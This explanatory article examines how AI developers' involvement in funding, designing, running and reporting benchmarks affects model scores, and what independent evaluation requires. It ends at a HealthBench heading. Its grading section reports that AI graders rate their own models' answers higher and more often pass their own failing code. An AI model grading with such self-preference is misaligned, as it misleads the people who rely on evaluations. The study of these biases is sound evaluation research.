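# "External" Benchmarks and Independent Benchmarking: How AI Developers' Involvement Affects the Tests of Their Models

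## What goes into a benchmark score, and who controls each step?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove used as a reference point for measuring heights, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues recount in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* Most of the benchmarks in the news test language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to write prose and computer code. Most of these benchmarks resemble a written exam, in which the model is given a question or a job and a person or a program marks its answer. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right.

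Developers, the companies and groups that build AI models, publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do. The benchmark often carries the name of another organization, such as a university or testing firm, so the announcement can present the score as outside evidence. Whether the score is independent of the developer depends on who carried out each step in producing it. There are at least eight steps between the first payment for a benchmark and the chart in a launch announcement, and the developer whose model is being tested can take part in all of them.

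### Training data and test data

A model learns from a training set, a collection of examples that an automatic procedure uses to adjust the model's internal numbers until its output fits them. Somebody then scores the model on a test set, a separate collection of questions with their answers. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Without it, a score would mean very little, because a large enough model can memorise the answer to every training question and still be useless on new ones. Testing the model on questions it hasn't seen shows whether what it learned carries over to new cases, which researchers call generalisation.

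Testing a model on held-out data has a statistical justification in its classical form. If the training and test sets are drawn at random from the same source, patterns that held in training will also hold in the test, so the share of test questions a model gets right is a fair estimate of the share it would get right on future questions from that source. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) set out this reasoning in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* and were surprised by how well the method held up despite misuse. Researchers had reused the same public test sets in thousands of papers, which should have made the results unreliable. Yet when others tested models built for ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, on new data, the models' ranking hardly changed. The percentage scores themselves do not carry over from one dataset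 to another, even when the two are similar, according to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

Language models disrupt the arrangement because they train on much of the internet, which contains test sets. Outsiders cannot know which questions a model has already seen, and a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared for that particular test. This can happen through contamination, where test questions or answers are in the training data, or through test-set tuning, where a developer picks or adjusts a model by its test scores without training on the answers. Either way, a score of 75% is no longer a good estimate of how the model will do on work it has not seen.

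### From the first payment to a finished test

Suppose a developer, Halden, announces that its new model, Halden 3, scores 75% on RepoMend, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The company, model and benchmark are invented, but the practices in this example come from real benchmarks.

RepoMend needs funding because writing and annotating test cases takes a great deal of human labour, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out. The money may come from a research grant, a firm that sells testing or data, or a developer. Authorship gives a rough idea of who takes part. Among the articles catalogued for *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, 230 had only academic authors, 186 had both academic and industry authors, and 33 had only industry authors. Industry was therefore involved in nearly half, not counting any company funding for the purely academic articles,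 which a list of authors would not reveal. The payer can decide how large RepoMend will be and what kinds of expertise go into it, and can also write into the contract who will own the tasks and who may see them, which settles two later steps in advance.

The benchmark author, who may be a person or an organization, designs the test by deciding what it should measure, which tasks to include and what counts as a pass. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examined nine coding benchmarks from the reports on the leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models of October 2026. Their scoring rules varied considerably. In Vibe Code Bench, where models build web applications, a sequence of user actions passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. In FrontierCode's weighted score, failing any one "blocking" criterion reduces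 the score to zero. Changing rules like these can change scores even when the models stay the same. Of the eight benchmarks with enough documentation to judge, only two came with an explicit statement of the ability they were meant to measure.

Designing a benchmark also includes removing tasks, and a developer has already played a large part in this. SWE-bench is a collection of 2,294 real problems from Python software projects, each with the change that fixed it. OpenAI had 93 professional programmers check its tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, then released the approved ones as SWE-bench Verified (*UTBoost*, 2025). *RealSWE* (2026) reports that the programmers reviewed a random sample of 1,699 tasks, from which 500 were kept. The defects were real and the clean-up was useful, but it also meant that OpenAI decided which 500 tasks it and its competitors would later report scores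 on.

The next step is writing the tasks. Each RepoMend task would have a written description of the problem, a working copy of the software, and automatic checks of the repair. SWE-bench uses some checks that failed before the repair and must now pass, and others that passed before and must still pass, so a model cannot succeed by fixing one thing and breaking another. The task writers may be academics, hired specialists or the software's maintainers, and they may have help from a model. For Vibe Code Bench, a pipeline built on OpenAI's GPT-5 generated the specifications, and human reviewers then refined them.

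Whoever writes a task controls its difficulty and wording and knows the answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example of a small slip from an audit of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. A task requires a script without specifying where to save it, but the checks cover only one location, so a sound solution saved elsewhere fails. Ten tasks like that in RepoMend would lower a model's score by up to two percentage points, but wouldn't affect a model that happened to save its files in the expected place. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) raises the possibility that designers pick examples that favour particular kinds of model, intentionally or not, though this is hard to detect from outside.

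The author's institution usually owns the benchmark, unless the contract gives ownership to the funder. The owner decides whether to publish the tasks, whether to repair faulty ones and when to issue a new version. Terminal-Bench had reached version 4.0 by October 2026, and scores on different versions are not directly comparable, even if the chart uses the same name. Some material is outside the author's control. SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, includes 276 problems from start-ups' private code, which cannot be released for legal reasons (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025).

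### Access and the test run

Access is a separate step from ownership because a party can see the tasks without owning them, and anyone who sees them can train a model on them. Everyone has access to RepoMend if it is public, while the owner decides who has access if it is private. Many authors compromise by keeping part of the test set from developers, called a held-out set, and using scores on it to check scores on the rest. *SWE-Bench Pro* has 731 public problems and 858 private ones, which are similar in kind but come from different software projects. If a model does much better on the public problems, something other than skill has probably raised its score on them. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a testing programme in which models are not exposed to the test data beforehand, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation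 Program*.

Test questions are hard to keep secret once testing starts. If Halden 3 runs only on Halden's computers, anyone testing it has to send the questions there. Sculley and colleagues therefore propose treating test data as leaked as soon as someone shares it online or sends it to a model. This rule is strict, since a question sent to a company's server may not end up in training, but the tester usually can't check whether it did.

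Next, somebody runs the model using a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits with which a model takes a benchmark. In a coding test, the harness gives the model the task description, lets it read and edit files and run commands, and stops it when time or money runs out. Halden may run the model itself, or an outside evaluator, meaning a body other than the developer, may do so. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, reports that switching the harness alone changed results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

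A score also depends on which problems are counted and how many attempts the model gets. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. If Halden had done the same and solved 358 of 477, it could report 75%. Counting the missing 23 as failures would give 71.6%, and counting them as successes would give 76.2%. The number of attempts can matter far more. If a model has a 75% chance of solving each task and gets three independent tries, it solves about 98% of the tasks when one success is enough, but only 42% when all three tries must succeed, as Anthropic calculates. Both are legitimate measurements, but the first shows whether the model can solve a task at least once, while the second shows how consistently it does so.

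Whoever runs the test can therefore raise or lower the score without changing the tasks. Even so, the harness need not be identical for every model, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what the model can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, makes this point in favour of some tailoring. But tailoring makes scores harder to compare. If Halden spends a month fitting the harness to its own model and an afternoon fitting it to a competitor's, part of the gap between their scores comes from that difference in effort.

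### How much of the score is chance

Halden 3 solved 375 of RepoMend's 500 tasks. Had the author happened to collect 500 other tasks of the same kind, the model might have solved 366, or 383. The standard error measures the typical size of that wobble. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. Here that is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 0.0194, or about 1.9 percentage points. The usual 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 71% to 79%.

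If a competitor scores 77%, its 2-point lead over this model could easily be luck. The standard error of the difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is 2.7 points. Comparing the two models task by task is more precise, because they tend to fail on the same hard tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error of the difference drops to 1.9 points, but the lead is still well within the range of chance.

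The formula assumes that each task is drawn independently. If RepoMend took fifty tasks from one piece of software, a model that handles that software badly would fail many of them together, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula's estimate. Miller found that it was three times as large on one reading test with many questions about each passage. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

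The standard error accounts only for chance. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve it, but would not correct the score if Halden had seen the test in advance or fitted the harness to its own model. The differences that Epoch AI found between harnesses are several times larger than 1.9 points, and the chart's error bars would not include them.

### Reporting and publication

By this stage Halden probably has results from several benchmarks and more than one harness, and someone there decides which to include in the announcement. Companies choose differently. Of the nine coding benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues found in the three reports, only two appeared in all three. An outside evaluator decides for itself which of its results to publish, unless an agreement gives Halden a say.

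The last step is publication. Halden can put the 75% in a blog post, a research paper or a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. The publisher decides how much to disclose about the run, and developers disclose very little. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results and checked them for the basic settings needed to repeat each test. In 180 cases, both the developer and somebody else had reported on the same model and benchmark. The outsiders disclosed only 16.6% of those settings on average, and the developers disclosed none. Readers usually have no second figure to check against either, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of all pairings of model and benchmark.

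Eriksson and colleagues found in their review of the research that benchmark scores help attract customers and investors, which gives developers a financial reason to pursue high ones. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI. Chief executives read out scores to shareholders, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* counts procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. A developer also has the model before anyone else, so it can have a full table of scores ready on release day, when attention is highest, while outside evaluators may still be struggling to get the model to run properly. Most published scores do not come from developers. In the collection of Reuel and colleagues, results that only the developer had reported made up 15.1% for benchmarks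 in which a model carries out a longer job with tools, and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. But most of the public first sees a new model's scores in the launch announcement, and even the findings of outside assessors tend to be released that way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that these findings most often appear in system cards and related publications, and that system cards frequently mention the assessors only in the abstract, with little detail about their methods.

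## What does "external" mean, and what would "independent" require?

When a developer says that its model did well on an external benchmark, "external" may mean that outsiders wrote the questions, that anyone can download them, that an outside website displays the scores, or that an outside firm ran the test. Sometimes it means only that the developer has not labelled the benchmark as internal. All of these can be true of a benchmark that the developer paid for, helped to design or saw in advance.

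### Five senses of "external"

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, is external because people outside OpenAI wrote it. Epoch AI hired expert mathematicians for the job. But OpenAI funded the work, as *The Benchmark Trap* points out, and then used a FrontierMath score to advertise its o3 model.

SWE-bench Verified is external because it is public. Anyone can download its tasks and repeat a developer's test, which protects against made-up scores. But developers can also train on the tasks, and publishing them did not change the fact that OpenAI had selected them.

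Other scores look external because of where they appear. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, displays benchmark results on each model's page. Under the Community Evals system it launched in February 2026, any user, including the model's author, can submit a result. According to SoftwareSeni's *How Hugging Face Community Evals Are Replacing Black-Box Leaderboards*, a badge shows whether a score came from the author or the community, or has passed verification. Without the badge, a reader could easily mistake a developer's own figure for Hugging Face's.

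Even when outsiders run the test, the developer may still control who sees the results. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and also tests models, agreed to run tests for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. In its announcement, Scale AI said developers could take the tests and "choose whether to share the results" with the institute. A developer could therefore withhold a bad result from the government, and the results the institute received would tend to be the better ones.

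OpenAI designed, paid for and owns GDPval, which tests models on office work such as reports and spreadsheets. The benchmark is external only in the sense that nobody calls it internal. It has its own name, a research paper and some public tasks, so in a chart of scores it looks much like a university's benchmark, and readers can mistake it for an independent one even if nobody has said anything false.

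The term "third-party" causes similar confusion. A workshop report, Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, contrasts companies that write and grade their own tests with third-party evaluators, who can be more independent. But the company often picks the third party, which can limit that independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on "company-selected vendors". This is slightly overstated, since government institutes also test models, but it describes much of the market.

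The third party's task also matters. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, lists several uses for outside assessments, including confirming a developer's evaluations and adding independent methods. An assessor who repeats the developer's test in the same way can catch a miscalculation or an invented number, but will reproduce any advantage the test gives the developer's model.

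### Seven questions about independence

Independent benchmarking requires that the developer control neither the content of the test, nor its running, nor the publication of results, and that it have no hold over the people who do. A reader can check this by asking seven questions about any score:

- Who paid for the benchmark and for the test?
- Who wrote the tasks?
- Who owns them?
- Who saw the questions or answers beforehand?
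- Who ran the test, and on which version of the model?
- Who could have stopped publication?
- Does the tester depend on the developer for money or access?

Evaluators are often independent of AI companies in some respects but not others. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, is funded by donations, but AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. A company that doesn't fund METR could still make its work difficult by refusing it access to the next model before release.

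One organisation can also write the tasks while another runs them. In 2025 a group of government AI institutes jointly tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. The institutes leading the exercise ran those tasks and supplied the scoring methods, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, use the case to distinguish "content authority", which means contributing tasks, from "framework authority", which means deciding what counts as harm and how to score it. Similarly, a university that writes questions for a developer's benchmark may choose every question and still have no say in the scoring.

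Even a tester who runs the whole evaluation may not have the model that customers will use. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, often works on versions that developers have not yet released. It asks for a version as close as possible to the final product, and for one without safety filters, to see what the model could do if somebody got past them. It then reports which versions it received. This is sensible, but the developer still chooses which versions to send. A result for one version is also weak evidence about a later one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recommend a fresh review whenever the developer releases an update.

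Seeing a report before publication is importantly different from being able to stop it. SecureBio shows developers its reports in advance so that they can point out confidential business information, which it may remove. Developers cannot have a result removed because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio cuts something, it tells readers whether the cut affects its conclusions.

The question about dependence is the hardest to answer well, because the best testing often requires the developer's help. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as a check based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", which only the developer can grant. A tester with an ordinary paid account needs no special help from the developer, but learns only what any customer could. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluations usually happen because a company has volunteered for or commissioned them, and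 that the company sets the terms either way. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody has asked them to be.

Independence is a matter of degree, because a tester can be free in some respects and not in others. Adan and colleagues graded it on four levels for African projects that had tested AI systems. They rated a team's independence "none" if it had no documented control over choosing what to test, running the test or publishing the results, and "minimal" if it contributed material but could not run or continue the test. They rated it "partial" if the team controlled design and publication but relied on resources that somebody could take away, and "high" if only its budget limited it.

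Only two of the twelve projects in the study reached "high", and both controlled their own computing as well as the design. Uhura, a benchmark in African languages, reached only "partial". An African research community designed it but tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' own commercial services, with free credits from OpenAI, and several of the paper's co-authors were affiliated with a model provider. No project that controlled only the design got beyond "partial". The definition of independence included the ability to run and repeat a test, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, which makes this finding less striking. Still, it is a useful warning about benchmarks whose only claim to independence is that outsiders designed them.

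### Five benchmarks compared

The table gives short answers for five well-known tests. "Developers" means the makers of any model tested on the benchmark, unless the table names a specific developer.

| Benchmark | Who paid? | Who wrote the tasks? | Who owns them? | Who saw them beforehand? | Who runs the test, and on which version? | Who can hold back results? | Does the tester depend on developers? |
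|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Academic funders; OpenAI for the screening | Academics, from real software problems; OpenAI chose the 500 | Open to everyone | Potentially every developer | Often the developer, on a version it picks; outsiders on released models | Each developer, for its own runs | Outsiders need only ordinary access |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI, for most of it | Mathematicians hired by Epoch AI | OpenAI, for most of it | OpenAI, apart from a held-out part | Epoch AI, mainly on released models; OpenAI on its own | OpenAI, for its own runs | Epoch AI took OpenAI's money to build it |
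| GDPval | OpenAI | Professionals hired by OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI saw all; anyone can see the public part | OpenAI; outsiders on the public part | OpenAI, for its own runs | OpenAI is itself a developer |
| Arena | Investors and customers, including developers | Its users, as they vote | Arena | Nobody sees new prompts, but developers get some past ones | Arena, on released models and private variants | Developers, for private variants | Yes, for models and for income |
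| NIST's face recognition tests | US government | NIST, using government photographs | US government | No developer | NIST, on software the developer sends in | NIST decides | Only for taking part |

NIST's tests come closest to independent benchmarking. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe how NIST keeps its test photographs secret, often even after a test is over, and runs every company's software under the same conditions. But each company still decides whether to take part and which version of its software to submit.

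The answers also depend on whose model is being scored. If OpenAI reports a GDPval score for its own model, it is using a test it wrote. If Anthropic reports one for its own model, the test comes from outside Anthropic, but a competitor wrote it. That rules out some kinds of favouritism and makes others possible. A benchmark's independence therefore varies by developer, and the seven questions need to be asked again for each one.

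### How existing standards define independence

Other industries already use definitions stricter than the everyday meaning of "external". ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for product testing and certification, distinguishes three kinds of assessment. In a first-party assessment, the product's supplier checks it. In a second-party assessment, somebody with an interest in using the product checks it, such as a bank testing a chatbot that it may buy. A third-party assessor must be independent of the supplier and have no interest in using the product. A firm with a different name from the developer is therefore not necessarily a third party.

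ISO/IEC 17020, a standard for inspection bodies, deals with organisations that don't fit neatly into those categories. Its 2012 edition describes three types. A type A body is fully separate from anyone who designs, makes, supplies, buys or uses the items it inspects. Type B is an in-house unit that inspects only for its parent organisation. Type C may belong to a company that designs or makes such items, and may also inspect for outsiders, provided that the company keeps inspection separate from its other work. Although the standard doesn't cover AI benchmarks, NIST's face recognition programme resembles type A, and a developer's internal testing team resembles type B if it is a distinct unit. OpenAI's use of GDPval to score its competitors' models is nearer to type C, because OpenAI builds models of the same kind.

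Financial auditing distinguishes independence in fact from independence in appearance. Auditors are independent in fact if outside pressure does not affect their judgement. They are independent in appearance if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would see no reason to doubt them. Nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, so the rules mostly concern things people can check, such as shareholdings, fees and recent jobs. FrontierMath shows why both kinds of independence matter, because OpenAI's funding and ownership of the benchmark gave outsiders reason to doubt the scores, whether or not they changed any.

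AI testing has its own standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to 4 December 2025. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations that Transluce, a non-profit, founded and chairs. SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, groups its requirements under five headings: evaluators should have enough access and resources, minimise conflicts of interest, decide on their own methods and conclusions, describe their methods openly, and protect sensitive information. On access, Adan and colleagues summarise the minimum as being free to ask the model open-ended questions, and the ideal as being able to see its internal workings.

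The central rule on control is that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, with the help of a checklist. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this leaves large gaps. One item on the checklist is whether staff working on an evaluation "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Somebody who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, could answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites METR's recent assessment of Anthropic, in which the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

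The example supports the criticism of the checklist, but it is less damaging to AEF-1 as a whole, because the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broader than the checklist. Bak-Coleman also cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks. Still, an evaluator could fill in the whole checklist correctly and leave the reader to find the important fact elsewhere.

Another gap is that the rule on control concerns the developer whose model is being tested, so it does not by itself prevent a rival from controlling the tester. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its assessors would be Goodfire, an AI research company in which Anthropic had invested in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but the stake alone would not disqualify Goodfire. Nothing in the public announcements shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire,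 as Bak-Coleman says. Medical guideline committees in the United States already have a stricter rule on ties to competitors. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with ties to a competing product's maker join the discussion, but not vote on the affected recommendations.

Donations raise a harder problem because they are the usual alternative to developers' money. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) connects many of the Forum's members to donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good, and to staff who have moved between AI companies, charities and testing organisations. "Funded by donations" is therefore an incomplete answer to who paid, since a donor may own shares in an AI company or have strong views about what the tests should find. The ties the paper describes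 don't show that anyone has altered a result.

Newer proposals are stricter than AEF-1 about business ties. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies with access similar to an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about such arrangements, calls for evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, that do no other significant business with them, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings. Under these conditions, a firm that earned most of its income selling training data to a developer could not be its embedded evaluator, even if it disclosed every sale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators, because growing used to the company and its people can gradually influence them.

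Legislators have begun to write independence into law, though in less detail. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois law of July 2026 that requires the largest developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028 by outside auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of them. California's SB 813, from September 2026, lets testing organisations earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. It does not require developers to use these organisations.

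These rules all concern the organisation that does the testing. Even if GDPval were run by an outside evaluator that followed them all, it would not be independent of OpenAI, because OpenAI chose the tasks.

### Neutral tests can be wrong

Independence removes only one of many sources of error, the influence of a party that wants a particular result. In the joint exercise on AI agents, government institutes ran the tests without a developer in charge, yet the automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The institutes had no obvious reason to want inaccurate scores in Kiswahili. The scoring tool they had built worked poorly in that language, and the participants best placed to notice had little control over the tool.

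A developer's test can also be sound. OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench removed faulty tasks. When OpenAI first published results from its GDPval benchmark in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first, ahead of OpenAI's own models. That result is easier to believe than a win for an OpenAI model would have been, because OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from it.

A neutral test can even be less accurate than a biased one. Suppose that Halden 3, the invented model from the earlier example, would solve 70% of the programming jobs that customers bring to it, and a competitor's model would solve 72%. A university tests both on a benchmark in which a tenth of the tasks are broken and no model can pass them. The models score 63% and 64.8%. Both scores are about seven points too low, but the better model is still ahead. Halden then runs its own test, with no broken tasks and a harness carefully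 fitted to Halden 3, which adds four points to that model's score. Halden 3 now scores 74% and the competitor's model 72%. These scores are closer to the truth than the university's, but the weaker model comes first.

The university's test is more useful for choosing between the two models, while Halden's is more useful for learning how often the competitor's model will fail. Real faults are rarely this simple, as the Terminal-Bench task with the unstated file location showed, so a neutral benchmark can also rank models in the wrong order.

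Kalkar and colleagues accept that neutral evaluators may have opinions about AI, but expect them to keep those opinions from deciding the findings in advance. They warn that many evaluators share social circles and ideas with the staff of AI companies. An evaluator with no financial tie to a developer might still overlook the same risks as the developer's engineers because they all learned to think about AI in the same way.

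Checking accuracy therefore requires evidence about the test itself. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's questions private while publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They base this on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. Someone who distrusts the College Board can still check those studies for mistakes.

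## What can a developer influence by designing the benchmark itself?

Whoever designs a benchmark makes many decisions, most of which have several defensible answers. A developer that makes these decisions can raise its own model's score relative to a rival's without training on the questions or misreporting a result, and it may not notice that it has done so.

### Which abilities count

Halden, the invented developer from the earlier example, might build a coding test from bug fixes and feature additions. Say Halden 3 solves 85% of the bug fixes and 55% of the features, while a competitor's model solves 70% of each. With equal numbers of both tasks, the models tie at 70%. Halden 3 wins 79% to 70% if four-fifths of the tasks are bug fixes, but loses 61% to 70% if four-fifths are features. Halden could defend any of these mixes, because programmers do both tasks and the right proportion depends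 on the customer.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing what goes into a test as "not a neutral process". Authors usually leave many of their choices undocumented, which makes the result look natural. The VERA-MH benchmark, from the mental health company Spring Health, simulates conversations between chatbots and people who may be suicidal. Clinicians decided that 30% of the simulated people would be at high risk, 30% at medium, 30% at low and 10% at none. A different split could change which chatbot looks safest. Spring Health invited public comments for 60 days and published the code, so outsiders could at least see the choices and object to them.

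### Which tasks are kept

Benchmark authors often discard tasks that current models find easy, because a test that every model passes does not show differences between them. The effect of discarding these tasks depends on whose model the authors use to decide what is easy.

Suppose two equally able models, A and B, each solve 60% of 1,000 tasks. Their errors are independent, so knowing that A failed a task doesn't help predict whether B will. The author runs A, discards the 600 tasks it solved and keeps the 400 it failed. A now scores zero, or slightly more if the author runs it again and it happens to solve a few. B solves 60% of the 400, or 240 tasks. The two models now score 60 points apart, even though they are equally able and none of the tasks is flawed.

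If A is the developer's own model, which is usually the easiest for the developer to run, this filtering makes rivals look better. If A is a rival's model, it makes that rival look worse. Filtering against several models puts them all at a disadvantage to any model left out. *Benchmarking is Broken* makes this complaint about Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed. This gave any new model an advantage over those five.

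The gap is smaller in practice because models tend to fail on the same hard tasks. If two models have the same success rate p, and r is the correlation between their results, then

B's score on the tasks that A failed = p × (1 − r)

When p is 60%, B scores 60% if r is 0, 30% if r is 0.5 and 12% if r is 0.8. If the two models fail exactly the same tasks, both score zero, so the filter favours neither.

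Under this formula, a developer that filters against its own previous model can put its new model at a disadvantage to a rival's while making it appear to improve on the old one. A new model usually shares many weaknesses with its predecessor, so r might be 0.8 for the new model and 0.3 for the rival's. If all three models are equally able, the old one scores 0%, the new one 12% and the rival's 42%. The developer's launch chart would then show an improvement from 0% to 12%, even though the new model is no more able than the old one.

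### Who grades the answers

A program can grade questions that have one right answer, but grading medical advice or a business report takes judgement. Human experts are slow and expensive, so benchmark designers often use an AI model as the grader. For a developer, the obvious choice is its own model. OpenAI's models are the most common graders in medical benchmarking studies, according to a review cited in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026).

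AI graders tend to rate their own model's answers more highly than other graders do, which researchers call self-preference. Ansari and colleagues measured it with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. The researchers compared the rank an answer got from its own model with the average rank it got from the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model doesn't score higher on this measure by writing better answers.

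All eight graders ranked their own answers higher than the other graders ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Adding the models' names to the answers slightly reduced this self-preference, so hiding the names doesn't remove it. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large. A model may favor its own answers because it repeats its mistakes when grading. For example, if it has learned the wrong dose for a drug, it may give that dose in its answer and then accept it as a grader.

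AI graders can still favor their own work when the grading is broken into yes-or-no questions. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) counted how often AI graders passed work that had failed, using tasks that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. On the coding tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models. This is partly because GPT-5 mostly fails on hard problems, where errors are harder to spot. When the researchers grouped problems by difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. On the instruction-following tasks, the effect was much smaller and statistically clear for only two of the twelve graders.

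They also tested the graders on HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. No program can establish the correct verdicts there, so they used the majority verdict of five models as the reference. After allowing for how strict each grader was in general, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points out of 100. Google's small Gemma 3 4B overrated itself the most, by nearly 11 points. Meta's Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves, and GPT-5 did not overrate a smaller OpenAI model. The bias varies too much for a standard correction to scores. In the instruction-following tests, a majority vote among graders from several developers reduced the bias but did not remove it.

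### GDPval: a rival's model came first

OpenAI avoided most of this problem in GDPval, its test of office work, by using human graders for the main results. It hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and it has published 220 of them. For those 220, other professionals in the same occupation compared each model's work with a human expert's, without labels. The blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *GDPval* that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok, xAI's model, occasionally included its own name.

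Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led OpenAI's benchmark at launch, with graders judging its work at least as good as the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI simply built the test for its own model to win.

Some of OpenAI's design choices even helped Claude. OpenAI ran it through Anthropic's ordinary user interface so that it could use a new feature for creating files. Graders could consider appearance, which was Claude's main strength, whereas GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Claude also did best on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. If OpenAI had told graders to ignore layout, or had included more plain-text tasks, GPT-5 would probably have come closer to first place.

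Other choices affect how AI models in general compare with people. OpenAI picked occupations in which its own GPT-4o model classified at least 60% of the tasks as digital. It left out work that depends on private personal data, specialised company software or talking to colleagues, and it gave the models the full context of each task. When OpenAI cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. Patwardhan and colleagues list these limits, but a headline about AI approaching the level of experts leaves them out. Every AI company benefits from that headline, including OpenAI, so Claude's first place doesn't rule out this kind of influence.

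Human grading is hard for outsiders to repeat because each comparison took more than an hour. OpenAI therefore offers a free automatic grader built on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. It agreed with them less often on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to self-preference. Lower agreement alone doesn't show that the grader was too generous, but it is a reason to trust automatic GDPval scores less than those from human graders, especially for OpenAI's models.

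### HealthBench: the author's product came first

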